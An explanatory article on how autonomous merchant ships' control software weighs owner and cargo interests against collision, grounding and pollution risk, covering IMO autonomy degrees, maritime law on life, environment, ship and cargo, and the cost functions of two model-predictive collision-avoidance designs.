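# How autonomous ships weigh owner and cargo interests against collision, grounding and pollution

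## Autonomous ships, their controllers and the interests at stake

An autonomous ship is a merchant ship that can operate to some degree without human action on board. Its software takes over choices that the master, the officer in command, makes on a crewed ship. One such choice is which passage to take when shallow water lies near the direct way into port. A short passage runs close to the shoals, while a longer one stays in deep water. The short passage brings the cargo in some hours earlier and burns less fuel, but it raises the chance that the ship runs aground, tears its hull and spills oil on a coast whose inhabitants gain nothing from the hours saved. The software's choice depends on numbers that somebody entered before the ship sailed. Lawyers, control engineers and economists all have views on what those numbers should be.

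### Ships that navigate themselves and still carry people

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that makes the rules for shipping, calls an autonomous ship a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. Ørnulf Jan Rødseth of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF Ocean distinguishes autonomous ships from unmanned ones in a 2018 paper in Lee and Rødseth's *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. An autonomous ship may have a full crew, while an unmanned ship has none and therefore needs some autonomy, if only for when its link to the shore fails.

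The IMO sorts these ships into four degrees, which Carey (2023), in *Contractual and tortious maritime liability regimes and the introduction of autonomous vessels*, sets out:

- Degree one: seafarers on board run the ship with automated processes and decision support. Some operations may run unsupervised at times, but people stand ready to take over.
- Degree two: people at another location control the ship, and seafarers on board can take over.
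- Degree three: people at another location control the ship, and nobody is on board.
- Degree four: the ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

These categories are broad, and Carey notes that a ship may move between them during one voyage. They also do not separate where the people are from how much the machine does. Rødseth instead proposes describing a ship by three separate factors: how complex the operation is, how far automation goes, and whether operators are present, aboard or ashore.

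The Nippon Foundation (2026), the philanthropic body that funds the MEGURI2040 programme, reported in August that four ships in Japan were navigating themselves on regular commercial routes. According to The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2026), the 135-metre container ship Genbu has carried cargo between Kobe and Tokyo since 30 January 2026. The other three are a ferry for up to 500 passengers, a smaller container ship, and a vehicle-carrying cargo ship whose route has heavy fishing traffic and thick fog. The foundation rates their systems as equivalent to Level 4, a grade it borrows from the car industry because the IMO is still discussing one for ships. Level 4 means fully automated operation in a designated area under certain conditions, and is different from the IMO's degree four. According to The Nippon Foundation's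 *World’s First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan* (2026), the ferry keeps an experienced crew who can override the system by hand. On Genbu, the foundation aims to lighten the crew's work as far as possible. The programme also aims to make half of Japan's coastal fleet crewless by 2040. That will require new legislation, according to *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation*.

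Norwegian plans for crewless ships seem to have slipped. In 2023 Carey reported that the Yara Birkeland, an 80-metre electric cargo ship, would be fully autonomous by 2024, and that two electric ferries between Moss and Horten would run without crews two years after delivery in 2022. Krogness reports in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* that in the summer of 2026 the electric ship Marit, built to cross the Oslofjord without crew, still had two people aboard and was waiting for final approval. Krogness also describes three ships that share one chief engineer, who works ashore. The operators want to move the navigator ashore next, and then the captain.

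Most vessels with nobody aboard are small survey and research craft. The 24-metre Reach Remote 1 maps and inspects the seabed, and the research ship Mayflower crossed the Atlantic in 2022. There are probably no crewless cargo ships in regular trade, or almost none. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president of the classification society ABS, which inspects and certifies ships, sees attention moving from fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported ones. Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, an article on the voluntary safety code that the IMO adopted in May 2026, expects crewed ships to dominate for the foreseeable future.

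### What the accident record can and cannot support

Owners want autonomous ships partly because crews are expensive and hard to find, and partly for safety. The European Maritime Safety Agency's *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2025* counts 26,751 casualties and incidents between 2015 and 2024. In 54.2% of the cases that authorities investigated, at least one accident event was a human action. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (Gezer, Kaya and colleagues, 2026), a study of how a ship's software can account for risk when planning a route, cites this figure.

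IIMS's *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2025 report published by EMSA*, a summary of the same overview by a marine surveyors' institute, gives two higher percentages. Investigators linked 64.5% of accident *events* to human action, and 78.8% of investigated casualties involved the human element when contributing factors are also counted. The Nippon Foundation's claim that human error "accounts for about 80%" of marine accidents is stronger than any of these figures, since a human element can be present in an accident without being an error or the main cause.

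None of these numbers is an estimate of how many accidents software would prevent. A casualty that involved a human action may also have involved a failed engine, and casualty statistics leave out the voyages on which somebody aboard noticed a problem and dealt with it in time. Gezer and colleagues also caution that the accidents that still happen to a crewless ship may end worse, because nobody is aboard to contain the damage. This affects how to weigh the interests at stake as well as whether to build such ships. The same grounding may deserve more weight on a crewless ship because a small leak can become a large one, but less because no crew members' lives are at risk. Which effect is larger presumably depends on the ship and what it carries.

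More than half of the casualties in EMSA's overview happened in internal waters, which include ports. Traffic is dense there, so the figure does not measure the danger per mile, but a ship in these waters may have to choose between a short route in and a long one.

### Four layers of decision

The choice between the two passages comes up more than once, because an autonomous ship's software works in layers that cover different spans of time. Gezer and colleagues distinguish mission planning for a single voyage, path planning over minutes, and feedback loops that correct for disturbances many times a second. Collision avoidance fits between path planning and the feedback loops.

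The voyage plan sets the departure, speed and broad route. Commercial interests have the most influence at this stage because these choices can save or waste many hours and a lot of fuel. The plan can also improve safety at fairly low cost. Rødseth points out that a planner can time the transit of narrow waters so that the ship does not meet larger ships there.

Path planning then sets a route that avoids shallows and traffic. Gezer and colleagues simulated this for a vessel with the dimensions of a 36-metre research ship entering the Norwegian harbour of Kristiansund through a narrow passage with shallow water on both sides. The planner started a new search as soon as the last one ended, using the latest snapshot of the surroundings, and the route changed during a single transit as another vessel moved through the area. Grounding is a main concern at this layer because it can damage the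 hull and harm the coast and the sea. The length of the route represents the owner's interest in saving time.

The collision-avoidance layer decides whether to turn, slow down or hold course and speed when another vessel comes close. The people on that vessel have the most at stake in this decision, and the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGs) apply directly to it. The feedback loops at the bottom correct for wind and current to keep the ship on the course and at the speed the upper layers have chosen. Little is left to weigh there except fuel use and wear on the machinery.

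Each layer limits the choices of the next. If the planned route runs between two shoals, the collision-avoidance software cannot turn the ship far to avoid a ferry, however much weight its designers gave to the ferry's passengers.

### How a choice becomes a sum

To compare options, the software uses a cost function: a formula that gives each candidate route or manoeuvre a number. The controller picks the lowest. In its simplest form the formula is

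total cost = (weight 1 × term 1) + (weight 2 × term 2) + …

A term measures something about the option, such as the hours it takes or a danger score. A weight is a multiplier that sets how much a term counts relative to the others. "Cost" here doesn't have to mean money.

In an invented example, the short passage takes 6 hours and has a danger score of 0.10, while the deep one takes 9 hours and has a score of 0.02. Each hour has a weight of 1. If danger has a weight of 20, the short passage totals 6 + 2 = 8 and the deep one 9 + 0.4 = 9.4, so the ship goes past the shoals. With the same sea, ship and cargo but a danger weight of 60, the totals are 12 and 10.2, so the ship takes the deep water. The choice switches at a danger weight of 37.5.

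Designers may not want to trade some things at all. For these they use a constraint, a hard limit that a plan must satisfy whatever it would save elsewhere. In the Kristiansund simulation, the planner treated water shallower than 6 metres as closed, so no saving in distance could justify a track across it.

Collision avoidance systems commonly apply weights and limits through model predictive control (MPC). The controller simulates a set of candidate actions over a short period ahead, discards those that break a hard limit, and scores the rest with the cost function. It applies the action with the lowest score, then repeats the process moments later with new readings.

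Gezer and colleagues follow standard usage in defining a hazard as anything that could do harm, such as a shoal or a ship on a crossing course. A hazardous event is the start of a chain of events that ends in damage if nobody controls it. The two that matter most here are a collision, in which the ship strikes another vessel, and a grounding, in which it strikes the bottom. They treat an oil spill as a consequence of one of these events, so pollution enters the danger term through the severity of the collision or grounding. The model has to estimate that severity separately from the event's likelihood. The severity estimate takes into account the rescue resources at hand, since they can limit the harm after the event.

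### Who gains and who stands to lose

The owner has the most direct interest in the short passage. Rødseth places ships among industrial systems with high value, high potential for damage and an absolute need to be cost-effective. Removing the crew adds to the commercial incentive, because a ship without living quarters and much of the safety equipment costs less and carries more. But the owner can also lose the ship, or its earnings while it is under repair, and must pay any compensation the law awards to others. A charterer, who hires the ship, often pays by the day and loses money when the voyage is slow or the ship is out of action. Cargo owners want their goods on time and intact. A three-hour delay may not matter to the owner of gravel but may matter a good deal to the owner of fresh fish, and either may lose the whole consignment in a grounding.

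Any crew and passengers risk their lives and gain little from an early arrival, while people on other ships risk theirs and gain nothing. Coastal communities can lose fishing, tourism and the use of a harbour, but some also depend on ships. In its case for automating ferries, The Nippon Foundation stresses that some 400 Japanese islands depend on regular ferry services. A ferry that waits for perfect conditions serves those islands badly. A spill near the shoals can severely damage the marine environment, but taking the longer route also harms it by burning more fuel on every voyage.

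The people who gain from a bolder plan are mostly not the people who would suffer if it failed. Liability law shifts some of the loss back to those who gain. Carey describes a mixed system in which claimants must generally show fault for collisions and cargo damage, while liability for pollution and passenger injury is strict, meaning that it does not depend on fault. An owner who cared only about money would therefore still count the part of the harm to others that they expected to pay for.

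### From judgement to stated numbers

Masters have always weighed these interests. A master looks at the chart, the weather and the traffic and decides, without having to say how many hours of delay would be justified to avoid a given chance of an oil spill. In software, that trade-off must be set in advance, for encounters that nobody has yet seen. If the software has no term or limit for an interest, that interest has a weight of zero. Shipping companies may already set some trade-offs in advance through standing orders to masters, for example on the minimum depth of water under the keel, but such orders leave most of the weighing to the person on the bridge.

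The Kristiansund study illustrates how much a designer can decide incidentally. Gezer and colleagues graded accident outcomes on a five-step scale whose top step, "catastrophic", covers loss of life, total loss of the vessel and a large oil spill in the harbour, so their planner treated these outcomes as equally severe. The scale omits cargo. These are simplifications for a demonstration. The method allows separate scales for people, the environment and the vessel, but somebody would have to decide whether to use them on a working ship.

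The problem remains even when people ashore are in charge. In the Norwegian arrangement that Krogness describes, one shore crew watches several ships and normally sees only the most critical information. The system alerts the crew when a ship runs into difficulty. Until then the ship follows its own cost function, and the designers' numbers also influence which situations count as difficult.

According to Carey, the legal scholar Barış Soyer argues that the ethical values of whoever designs the algorithms will show up in the ship's decisions, and that if such a decision damages a third party, a court may find it hard to say who was at fault. This is one of his five reasons for making liability for autonomous ships strict throughout. Carey sees difficulties in that solution but agrees about the problem, since liability at sea, whether strict or based on fault, has so far rested on the assumption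 that a human made the choice.

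## How maritime law ranks life, environment, ship and cargo

Existing law partly settles how a controller should weight life, the environment, the ship and its cargo. Lawmakers wrote the rules at different times for masters, salvors and the owners of ships and cargo, without setting out to rank these interests. Taken together, the rules put human life above commercial interests. They are much less clear about how to rank the marine environment against the ship, and they give almost no guidance on small risks.

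### What an owner may not order

The main treaty on ship safety is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), whose fifth chapter covers navigation. Regulation 34-1 of that chapter forbids the owner, the charterer, the operating company or anyone else to "prevent or restrict" any decision that, in the master's professional judgement, is "necessary for safety of life at sea and protection ...", as quoted in Knowledge of Sea's *Master's discretion* (2024), a study page for ships' officers. The chapter applies to all ships on all voyages, with exceptions such as warships (*SOLAS V on Safety of Navigation*, the British government's copy), so the regulation also protects the master of a coastal ship such as Genbu.

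The Department of the Environment, Transport and the Regions' *The Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997* (1997) brought into British law an earlier version of the rule, which protected decisions necessary for safe navigation. The current version refers to life and the marine environment, but not to the ship or the cargo. The master can therefore overrule a charterer who complains about a late arrival whenever life or the marine environment is at stake.

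But the rule covers only decisions that are *necessary*. If the deep passage from the earlier example cuts the chance of grounding in a gale from one in 100 to one in 10,000, a master can easily call that choice necessary. It is hard to call it necessary in calm weather if it cuts the chance from one in a million to one in two million and adds three hours. Owners may therefore still press for speed below some level of danger, which the regulation doesn't specify. In a controller, the rule would look like a hard limit on serious danger, with risk weighed against owner and cargo interests as usual below that limit.

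The International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which SOLAS makes mandatory for most commercial ships on international voyages, requires a company to state in its procedures that the master has "overriding authority" to make decisions about safety and pollution prevention. The company can't withdraw that authority through standing orders. For example, it may tell the master to arrive by six in the morning, but it may not make the master take a shorter passage if the master judges it unsafe.

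Both rules assume that pressure on a master comes as an order the master can refuse. An owner can exert the same pressure before the voyage, without giving an order, by buying a controller with the danger weight fixed at 20 rather than 60. Whether this "restricts" the master probably depends on whether the master can see the weight and override the controller's resulting decisions, but the text of regulation 34-1 doesn't settle this.

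### Life against the sea, and strangers against the schedule

Regulation 34-1 joins life and the marine environment with the word "and". The same action usually protects both, as when a ship stays off the rocks. The two conflict when, for instance, a leaking tanker can save its crew by heading for a sheltered bay, where the oil will do the most harm.

The pollution treaty, MARPOL, exempts oil discharges from its ban when they are necessary for "securing the safety of a ship or saving life at sea". This exception puts both life and the ship ahead of the environment, so it doesn't fit a simple order of life, environment, ship and cargo. It makes sense on a crewed vessel because protecting the ship usually protects the crew too. Read literally, though, it would also let a ship with nobody aboard discharge oil to save the hull. To follow the exception's purpose, a designer would have to make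 the ship's use of it depend on whether anyone is aboard.

When safety requirements conflict with security requirements, which guard against attack and intrusion, SOLAS requires the master to follow those needed for the ship's safety. It has no equivalent rule for conflicts between protecting the crew and protecting the coast.

The law most clearly puts life ahead of the owner's schedule, whatever the delay costs, in the duty to help people in distress. Regulation 33 of SOLAS chapter V obliges a master who learns that people are in distress, and who is in a position to help, to go to them with all speed. A master who is unable to go, or considers it unreasonable or unnecessary in the circumstances, must record the reason in the ship's log. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea limits the duty to what the master can do "without serious danger to the ship, the crew or the passengers",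 so helping strangers doesn't take priority over keeping the ship itself out of serious danger.

Cargo interests also rank below saving life. In the English case of *Scaramanga v Stamp* (1880), a ship carrying wheat met a disabled steamer. The people on the steamer could have been taken off, but the ship's master agreed to tow it into port for £1,000. The ship then ran aground and was lost with the wheat. The court held that a ship may leave its route to save life but not merely to save property, so the shipowner had to pay for the cargo. The Hague-Visby Rules, which govern many contracts for carriage by sea, have since allowed a detour to save either.

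This duty also applies to crewless ships. MarineLink, a shipping news site, reported in 2025 that the IMO's safety committee had decided that such ships should be able to assist people in distress. The IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* accordingly calls for a rescue plan specific to each ship, equipment that survivors can use without a crew's help, a safe place for them until they reach land, and a way for them to talk to the people ashore.

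The controller should give no weight to hours lost to a rescue, so the difficulty is in estimating whether the rescue would involve "serious danger", which excuses a ship from attempting it. One reason for this exception is to protect the rescuers' lives, and that reason doesn't apply when nobody is aboard. It seems right that an empty ship should accept more risk to save strangers than a crewed one, although the law of the sea lists danger to the ship as a separate excuse.

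### Collision rules that rely on judgement

When ships are in sight of one another, the COLREGs normally require a power-driven ship to keep out of the way of a sailing vessel, a vessel engaged in fishing and a vessel that cannot manoeuvre normally. These categories depend on how freely each vessel can move and what work it is doing, not on how many people it carries or what its cargo is worth. A ferry with 500 passengers must give way to a gravel carrier if their positions and courses require it. A controller that gave way according to the lives aboard each ship would weigh harm more carefully than the rules do, but it would break the rules that the other ship's crew expects it to follow.

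Rule 8 requires avoiding action, where circumstances allow, to be positive, made "in ample time" and with "due regard to the observance of good ...". A change of course or speed must be large enough for the other ship to notice easily. This can conflict with a cost function that penalises extra distance, because the function favours the smallest turn that clears the danger. A five-degree turn might be enough to clear the other ship comfortably and still fail because an officer on that ship didn't notice it and turned as well. A designer therefore has to assign a value to how noticeable a manoeuvre is, although this is neither a form of harm nor one of the interests at stake.

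Rule 17 applies to the ship that has the right to continue, called the stand-on ship. Its duties change as the other ship approaches:

- At first it must keep its course and speed.
- It may act once "it becomes apparent" that the other ship is not taking appropriate action.
- It must act once the other ship alone can no longer prevent a collision.

The rule gives no distances or times. Two ships crossing at right angles, each making 15 knots toward the same point, close at about 21 knots. At a range of three nautical miles they have eight and a half minutes left, and at one mile less than three. If a designer lets the stand-on ship act at three miles, it may turn just as the other ship begins a late but adequate turn. If the stand-on ship is a loaded tanker and waits until one mile, it may not have room to act effectively. The last stage is harder to identify because it depends on how fast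 the other ship can turn or stop, which the controller can only estimate.

Under Rule 2, a ship that complies with the rules can still be at fault if it neglects a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen" or by the special circumstances of the case. A ship may also depart from the rules when special circumstances make this "necessary to avoid immediate danger".

These provisions are hard to reduce to a formula. Their terms have no numerical values, so the designer of any working system must choose some. Those numbers would have to vary with the ship, its speed and the water around it, since a mile is a generous distance in a harbour but perhaps a tight one for two large tankers at sea. The exceptions are a harder problem. No list of special circumstances is complete, so the designer must also decide what the ship does in circumstances that weren't coded. Other ships can't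 predict software that departs from the rules too readily, but software that is too reluctant to depart from them will follow a rule into a collision.

Courts apply these standards after the event, and in England the judge can take advice from experienced mariners on what a competent seafarer would have done. Neither a controller nor a human master can run a test beforehand to check whether an action shows good seamanship. The open wording does allow one text to cover both a yacht and a supertanker. But a master judges one encounter at a time, while a software threshold applies to every encounter of every ship that runs it. A bad threshold is therefore more dangerous than one master's bad judgement, though also easier to find and correct.

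### When cargo or ship may be sacrificed

When only property is at risk, maritime law applies an old principle called general average. Someone may deliberately sacrifice part of the ship or cargo to save the rest, and everyone whose property benefits shares the loss. The York-Antwerp Rules, the standard terms that shipping contracts adopt for general average, require an extraordinary sacrifice or expense, "intentionally and reasonably" made for the common safety.

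In a hypothetical case, a ship worth $20 million carries $8 million of goods for one merchant and $2 million for another. It runs aground, and the crew throw the second merchant's goods overboard to refloat it. The ship and the remaining cargo survive. All the owners share the $2 million loss. The lost goods count toward the total value of $30 million because their owner will be compensated, so each owner bears one fifteenth of the value of their own property. The shipowner pays $1.33 million, the first merchant pays $0.53 million, and the second merchant bears the remaining $0.13 million instead of the full $2 million.

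Because the owners of the ship and cargo share the loss in proportion to what they had at stake, a controller can minimize the total loss of property regardless of who owns it. It can therefore give ship and cargo the same weight per dollar. The method also covers acts other than throwing goods overboard, such as flooding a hold to put out a fire or deliberately grounding a ship that would otherwise sink. A controller whose cost function treated every grounding as the worst possible outcome could never choose to ground the ship, even when that was the best option.

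General average covers much less than the controller has to weigh. It assigns no monetary value to lives, so they don't contribute to the sum. The York-Antwerp Rules largely exclude pollution damage. They also exclude losses caused by delay, so a merchant whose fruit rots during the repair gets no compensation for it. The word "intentionally" is also harder to apply to an autonomous ship. A human who orders a hold flooded intends the damage to the goods, but it is less obvious who intends it when software opens the valves. It would probably be a master who approved the plan or stood by while the software carried it out.

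### Paying salvors to keep the sea clean

Salvage law rewards people who save property at sea when they had no existing duty to do so. The traditional terms are "no cure, no pay", meaning that the reward comes out of the value saved and a salvor who saves nothing gets nothing. On those terms, nobody has a good commercial reason to help an old tanker worth less than the cost of the job, even if its oil threatens a whole coast.

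The 1989 Salvage Convention rewards salvors for protecting the environment in two ways. Courts must count a salvor's skill in preventing environmental damage when they set the ordinary reward, although the reward still can't exceed the value saved. Salvors can also receive special compensation for work on a ship that threatens the environment. If a salvor spends $3 million on such a ship and saves a wreck worth $1 million, the ordinary reward can't exceed $1 million, but special compensation guarantees the $3 million of expenses. If the salvor prevented or reduced environmental damage, a tribunal can add 30%, for a total of $3.9 million, or in an exceptional case double the expenses to $6 million. The shipowner pays whatever exceeds the ordinary reward. Many salvage contracts now replace this calculation with an agreed tariff that serves the same purpose.

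These payments attach money to protecting the sea, but they are a poor source of weights for a ship's controller. The convention defines environmental damage as substantial damage in coastal or inland waters and the areas next to them, so a spill in mid-ocean falls outside the definition. The criteria for the ordinary reward apply "without regard to the order in which they are presented", so the list is not a ranking. People whose lives a salvor saves owe the salvor no payment. Somebody who saves only lives can at most claim a share of what others earn for saving property or preventing pollution from the same ship. A controller with weights derived from salvage awards would therefore rank a cargo of steel above the crew. The law protects life through duties and uses money mainly to encourage voluntary work. Limits on liability and the funds that compensate victims of oil spills give a different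 set of figures.

### The MASS Code compares and does not rank

The IMO's MASS Code compares autonomous ships with conventional ones instead of ranking these interests for software. Under the Code, an autonomous ship should provide the safety, security and environmental protection "expected of a conventional ship". The same standard applies to approval and the required risk assessment.

The standard is a reasonable starting point, because nobody knows how to state an acceptable level of danger for every ship in the world. But the code does not specify whether the comparison applies to each kind of harm or to safety as a whole. Suppose crewed ships on some route have four groundings and one collision in every 10,000 voyages, while an autonomous ship would have one grounding and three collisions. Total accidents would fall from five to four, but some of the risk would shift from the coast to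 people on other ships. A designer could cause this shift just by changing the weights, and could still argue from the total that the ship is as safe as a crewed one.

The code's lists of things to protect do not help, as they keep changing order:

| Provision of the MASS Code | Order in which it lists what to protect |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment (7.1) | persons on board, environment, the ship itself |
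| Response when a ship leaves its operating limits (8.4.3) | human life, other ships, infrastructure, marine environment |
| Assessment of that response (8.4.4) | human life, marine environment, other ships, infrastructure |
| System design (9.1) | the ship itself, human life, marine environment, other ships, infrastructure |
| Software (10.3) | shipping, human life, marine environment |
| Avoiding collision and grounding (16.4.3) | the ship itself, other ships, marine environment |

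Paragraphs 8.4.3 and 8.4.4 are adjacent but list the marine environment in different positions, so the drafters are very unlikely to have meant the order as a ranking. A designer treating either list as a ranking would be more worrying than the inconsistency itself. The general duty to assess risk names persons on board but not people on other ships, although other provisions cover them. Cargo appears mostly as a source of danger, and delay does not appear as a harm.

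The risk assessment should identify hazards, remove them through design where possible and reduce the rest "as needed". Protective measures should be independent of one another, and their number should be proportional to the risk. The IMO adds a condition for avoidance manoeuvres that resembles a hard limit. Escaping one danger should not create another that presents "intolerable risk" to the ship, other ships or the marine environment. The code defines intolerable risk as a level "neither negligible nor tolerable", which gives no numerical threshold, so in practice the applicant and the flag state's maritime authority agree the criteria for each ship.

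The code is much firmer on responsibility. A human master must be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and must have the means to intervene. Several masters may take turns during one voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time. The master may work ashore only if no one is aboard the ship. Company procedures must maintain the master's overriding authority, so the ISM principle still applies when the master works ashore. The master must also approve any voyage plan that the software produces or modifies.

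That approval is a decision regulation 34-1 can protect. A master who sees a plan running close to a shoal can reject it before the ship sails. The protection is weaker in a close encounter, where the controller picks a new manoeuvre every few seconds and a master ashore may be watching other ships too. The IMO calls for an override that works immediately and "ample time" for an operator to understand the situation, but there is not always that much time in a close encounter. The master's authority over those manoeuvres is limited to having accepted the controller's numbers in advance.

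The voluntary code took effect on 1 July 2026 and applies to cargo ships under the first chapter of SOLAS. That chapter generally covers international voyages, so neither Genbu nor the Japanese ferry falls under the code unless Japan chooses to apply it. A draft of the adopting resolution urged coastal states to admit autonomous ships, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. But the adopted resolution urges governments to facilitate the ships' operation only if they comply with the code and with any further measures needed for safety in that government's waters. A state with a fragile coast could presumably use the second condition to ask for more caution than the flag state did.

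The IMO plans to develop a mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*. These dates may well slip. In 2022 the plan was to have a mandatory code in force on 1 January 2028 (Cain and Orford, 2022, *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code*). Several delegations already found the new dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*.

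Before then, the IMO wants governments to gather experience with the voluntary code. The working group ran out of time to plan this phase in May, so the committee passed the task to its next session, provisionally set for 14 to 18 December 2026. There it plans to decide, among other things, what data governments should report. The draft instructions in the IMO report do not mention the ranking of harms.

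### Whether crewless ships should always keep clear

One proposal would make the COLREGs simpler for software by requiring a crewless ship always to keep out of the way of a crewed one. Its controller would then never have to work out when a stand-on ship may stop holding its course and speed. The rule also has moral appeal, because people on fishing boats and ferries did not ask to share the water with experimental ships, and the owner who saves on crew would bear the extra time and fuel that caution requires.

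The stand-on system works because one ship gives way, the other keeps its course and speed, and both know which is which. If these duties depended on whether a ship has a crew, an officer at night would have to work that out from its lights. A wrong guess could lead both ships to turn, or neither. Ships can also change their mode of operation during a voyage, and some sail with a full crew while software does the steering. The rule would also leave unclear what two crewless ships should do when they meet.

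Crewed ships might also learn to exploit a container ship that always yields. Their skippers would lose nothing by cutting across its bow, and it may have to take evasive action repeatedly. In a narrow channel, it may have no room to do so. The current rules forbid small craft from impeding a ship that can navigate safely only within such a channel. Reversing that duty would replace a risk of collision with a risk of grounding, which would fall partly on the coast.

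Under the MASS Code, an autonomous ship should comply with the COLREGs like any other ship and has no privilege over conventional ships. The IMO wants all ships to coexist "without impeding or negatively impacting each other". This rules out the proposal that other ships give way to crewless ships as they do to vessels that cannot manoeuvre. The opposite rule, that crewless ships always give way, would grant them no privilege, but it would contradict Rule 17, which applies whether or not anyone is aboard.

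A designer can still get some of the benefit without a change in the law. The duty to hold course and speed begins only once a risk of collision exists. Before that, at long range in open water, a crewless ship may turn away from anything it meets, and its owner can make it as cautious as they are willing to pay for. In a crowded strait, ships may be too close together for it to turn away before a risk of collision exists.

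## How a weighted cost function chooses a manoeuvre

An owner who wants a more cautious ship has to change the numbers in its collision-avoidance software. Two published designs, both forms of model predictive control (MPC), show what those numbers are. *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection* (Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro, 2016) sets out scenario-based MPC. *The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (Eriksen, Breivik and colleagues, 2019) develops a related method for a small, fast boat.

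### One cycle of collision avoidance

Suppose an autonomous ship is following its planned route when a ferry appears on a crossing course. In scenario-based MPC, the controller first receives the position and speed of every nearby vessel from radar, cameras and the automatic identification system (AIS), through which ships broadcast their movements by radio.

The controller then generates 52 candidate manoeuvres by combining 13 courses with four engine commands. The courses range from a 90-degree turn to port (left) to a 90-degree turn to starboard (right), in steps of 15 degrees. The engine commands are: keep speed, slow ahead, stop and full reverse. One of the candidates is to carry on as planned.

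Next the controller predicts where each vessel will be. It assumes that the ferry will keep its present course and speed, and it simulates its own ship in more detail, including the rudder, engine, wind and current. The detail matters most for the stop command, because a stopped ship drifts. The simulation must extend well beyond the time the ship needs for a substantial turn, because the COLREGs require early action.

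The controller gives each of the 52 simulated futures a score and sends the course and speed with the lowest score to the autopilot. About five seconds later it repeats the process with new readings. Each simulation assumes that the ship holds the same action throughout, but the controller can choose a different one in the next cycle. Once the ferry is clear, carrying on as planned has the lowest score again and the ship returns to its route.

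A list of 52 candidates is crude. Each is a single action held throughout, and allowing one change partway would raise the number to 2,704 (52 × 52). But with a short list, the controller always finds the best candidate on it after a known number of simulations, whereas methods that search a continuous range can get stuck on a mediocre one. The 15-degree steps also rule out turns too small for the ferry's officer to notice.

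The straight-line prediction is a weak point because other vessels turn. Johansen and colleagues therefore also tested each candidate manoeuvre against futures in which the other vessels moved 1 metre per second faster or slower, or 3 degrees to either side. In one crowded crossing, the ship found a way through when it used only the simple prediction, but stopped and waited for the others to pass when it used the extra futures. The weights were the same in both runs, so a designer can also make a ship more cautious by adding predicted futures instead of changing the weights.

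### What scenario-based MPC counts

Johansen and colleagues call the score a hazard, and it has this form:

hazard = highest value of (collision cost × risk factor + rule penalty) + deviation cost + grounding penalty

The controller works out the part in brackets for every other vessel at every simulated moment and keeps only the highest value.

The collision cost is a weight multiplied by the square of the two ships' relative speed, because the energy of an impact grows in that way. The risk factor is zero while the other vessel stays outside a chosen safe distance. Inside that distance, with typical settings, it is

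risk factor = (1 / time until that moment) × (safe distance / predicted distance)⁴

For example, a ship might have a collision weight of 1, a relative speed of 10 metres per second and a predicted pass at half the safe distance one minute from now. The collision cost is then 100 and the risk factor is 16/60, so their product is about 27. If the pass were at three quarters of the safe distance, the product would be about 5.

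The rule penalty is a fixed amount that the controller adds when a candidate manoeuvre would break the COLREGs for head-on or crossing encounters. For example, another ship may approach head-on where a shoal leaves room for only a small turn to starboard, which leads to the close pass that scores 27. A turn to port would stay outside the safe distance but break the head-on rule. If slowing down would not help and the other terms are small, the ship turns to port when the rule penalty is 20, because 20 is less than 27, and to starboard when the penalty is 40. The controller therefore breaks a rule whenever doing so gives the lowest total, although the COLREGs allow a departure only when it is necessary to avoid immediate danger.

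The deviation cost penalises lost speed and changes of course, and it penalises turns to port more than turns to starboard. It also penalises switching away from the previous action, so that the ship doesn't keep changing manoeuvre in view of other vessels. The grounding penalty is based mainly on the electronic chart.

The cost function has no separate term for the owner's interest in saving time. The deviation cost covers both that interest and other ships' interest in a steady, predictable vessel. An owner could therefore raise the penalty for lost speed purely to save time and claim that it makes the ship more predictable. In one simulation, six vessels approached from starboard, and the ship turned to port and passed ahead of five of them. Johansen and colleagues note that a lower penalty for lost speed could have made the ship slow down or stop and let all six go first.

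The collision weight can vary with the other vessel's type and size, so a designer could give a ferry a higher weight than a gravel carrier. But because the controller keeps only the highest value, a plan that passes close to one ferry scores the same as one that passes equally close to three. This is hard to defend if the aim is to reduce expected harm.

The formula gives a collision a very high cost but forbids no manoeuvre outright, so the controller can still choose the least bad one when it can't avoid every vessel. Johansen and colleagues call the choice of all these parameters "critically important" and say it involves economic, ethical and legal considerations. They leave it to future research to find a systematic way of choosing them.

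### What branching-course MPC counts

Eriksen and colleagues wanted a controller that could cope with noisy radar, and that could plan several manoeuvres in a row instead of holding one action throughout. Theirs starts with 25 combinations of speed and course. Each of these branches into three courses, and each of those into three more, which gives up to 225 paths covering the next 55 seconds. The boat carries out only the first manoeuvre on the cheapest path before the controller plans again, five seconds later. The cost function has three terms:

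total cost = 1 × alignment + 6000 × avoidance + 4200 × transition

Alignment measures how far the boat strays from its desired track. The controller adds up the distance in metres over every second of the path, plus a term for pointing the wrong way. Avoidance adds up a penalty for being close to other vessels, which rises from 0 at the edge of an outer zone to 1 at the edge of a collision zone and can reach 2 inside it. The zones stretch further ahead of the other vessel and on its starboard side, so manoeuvres that follow the COLREGs get a lower penalty without a separate term for breaking the rules. Transition is 1 if the path starts with a change from the current plan and 0 otherwise.

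Even with a weight of 6000 against 1, there are limits to what the boat will do to keep clear. One second at the edge of the collision zone adds 6000 to the total, the same as being about 110 metres off track for the full 55 seconds. Changing the plan adds as much as being about 76 metres off track for that time.

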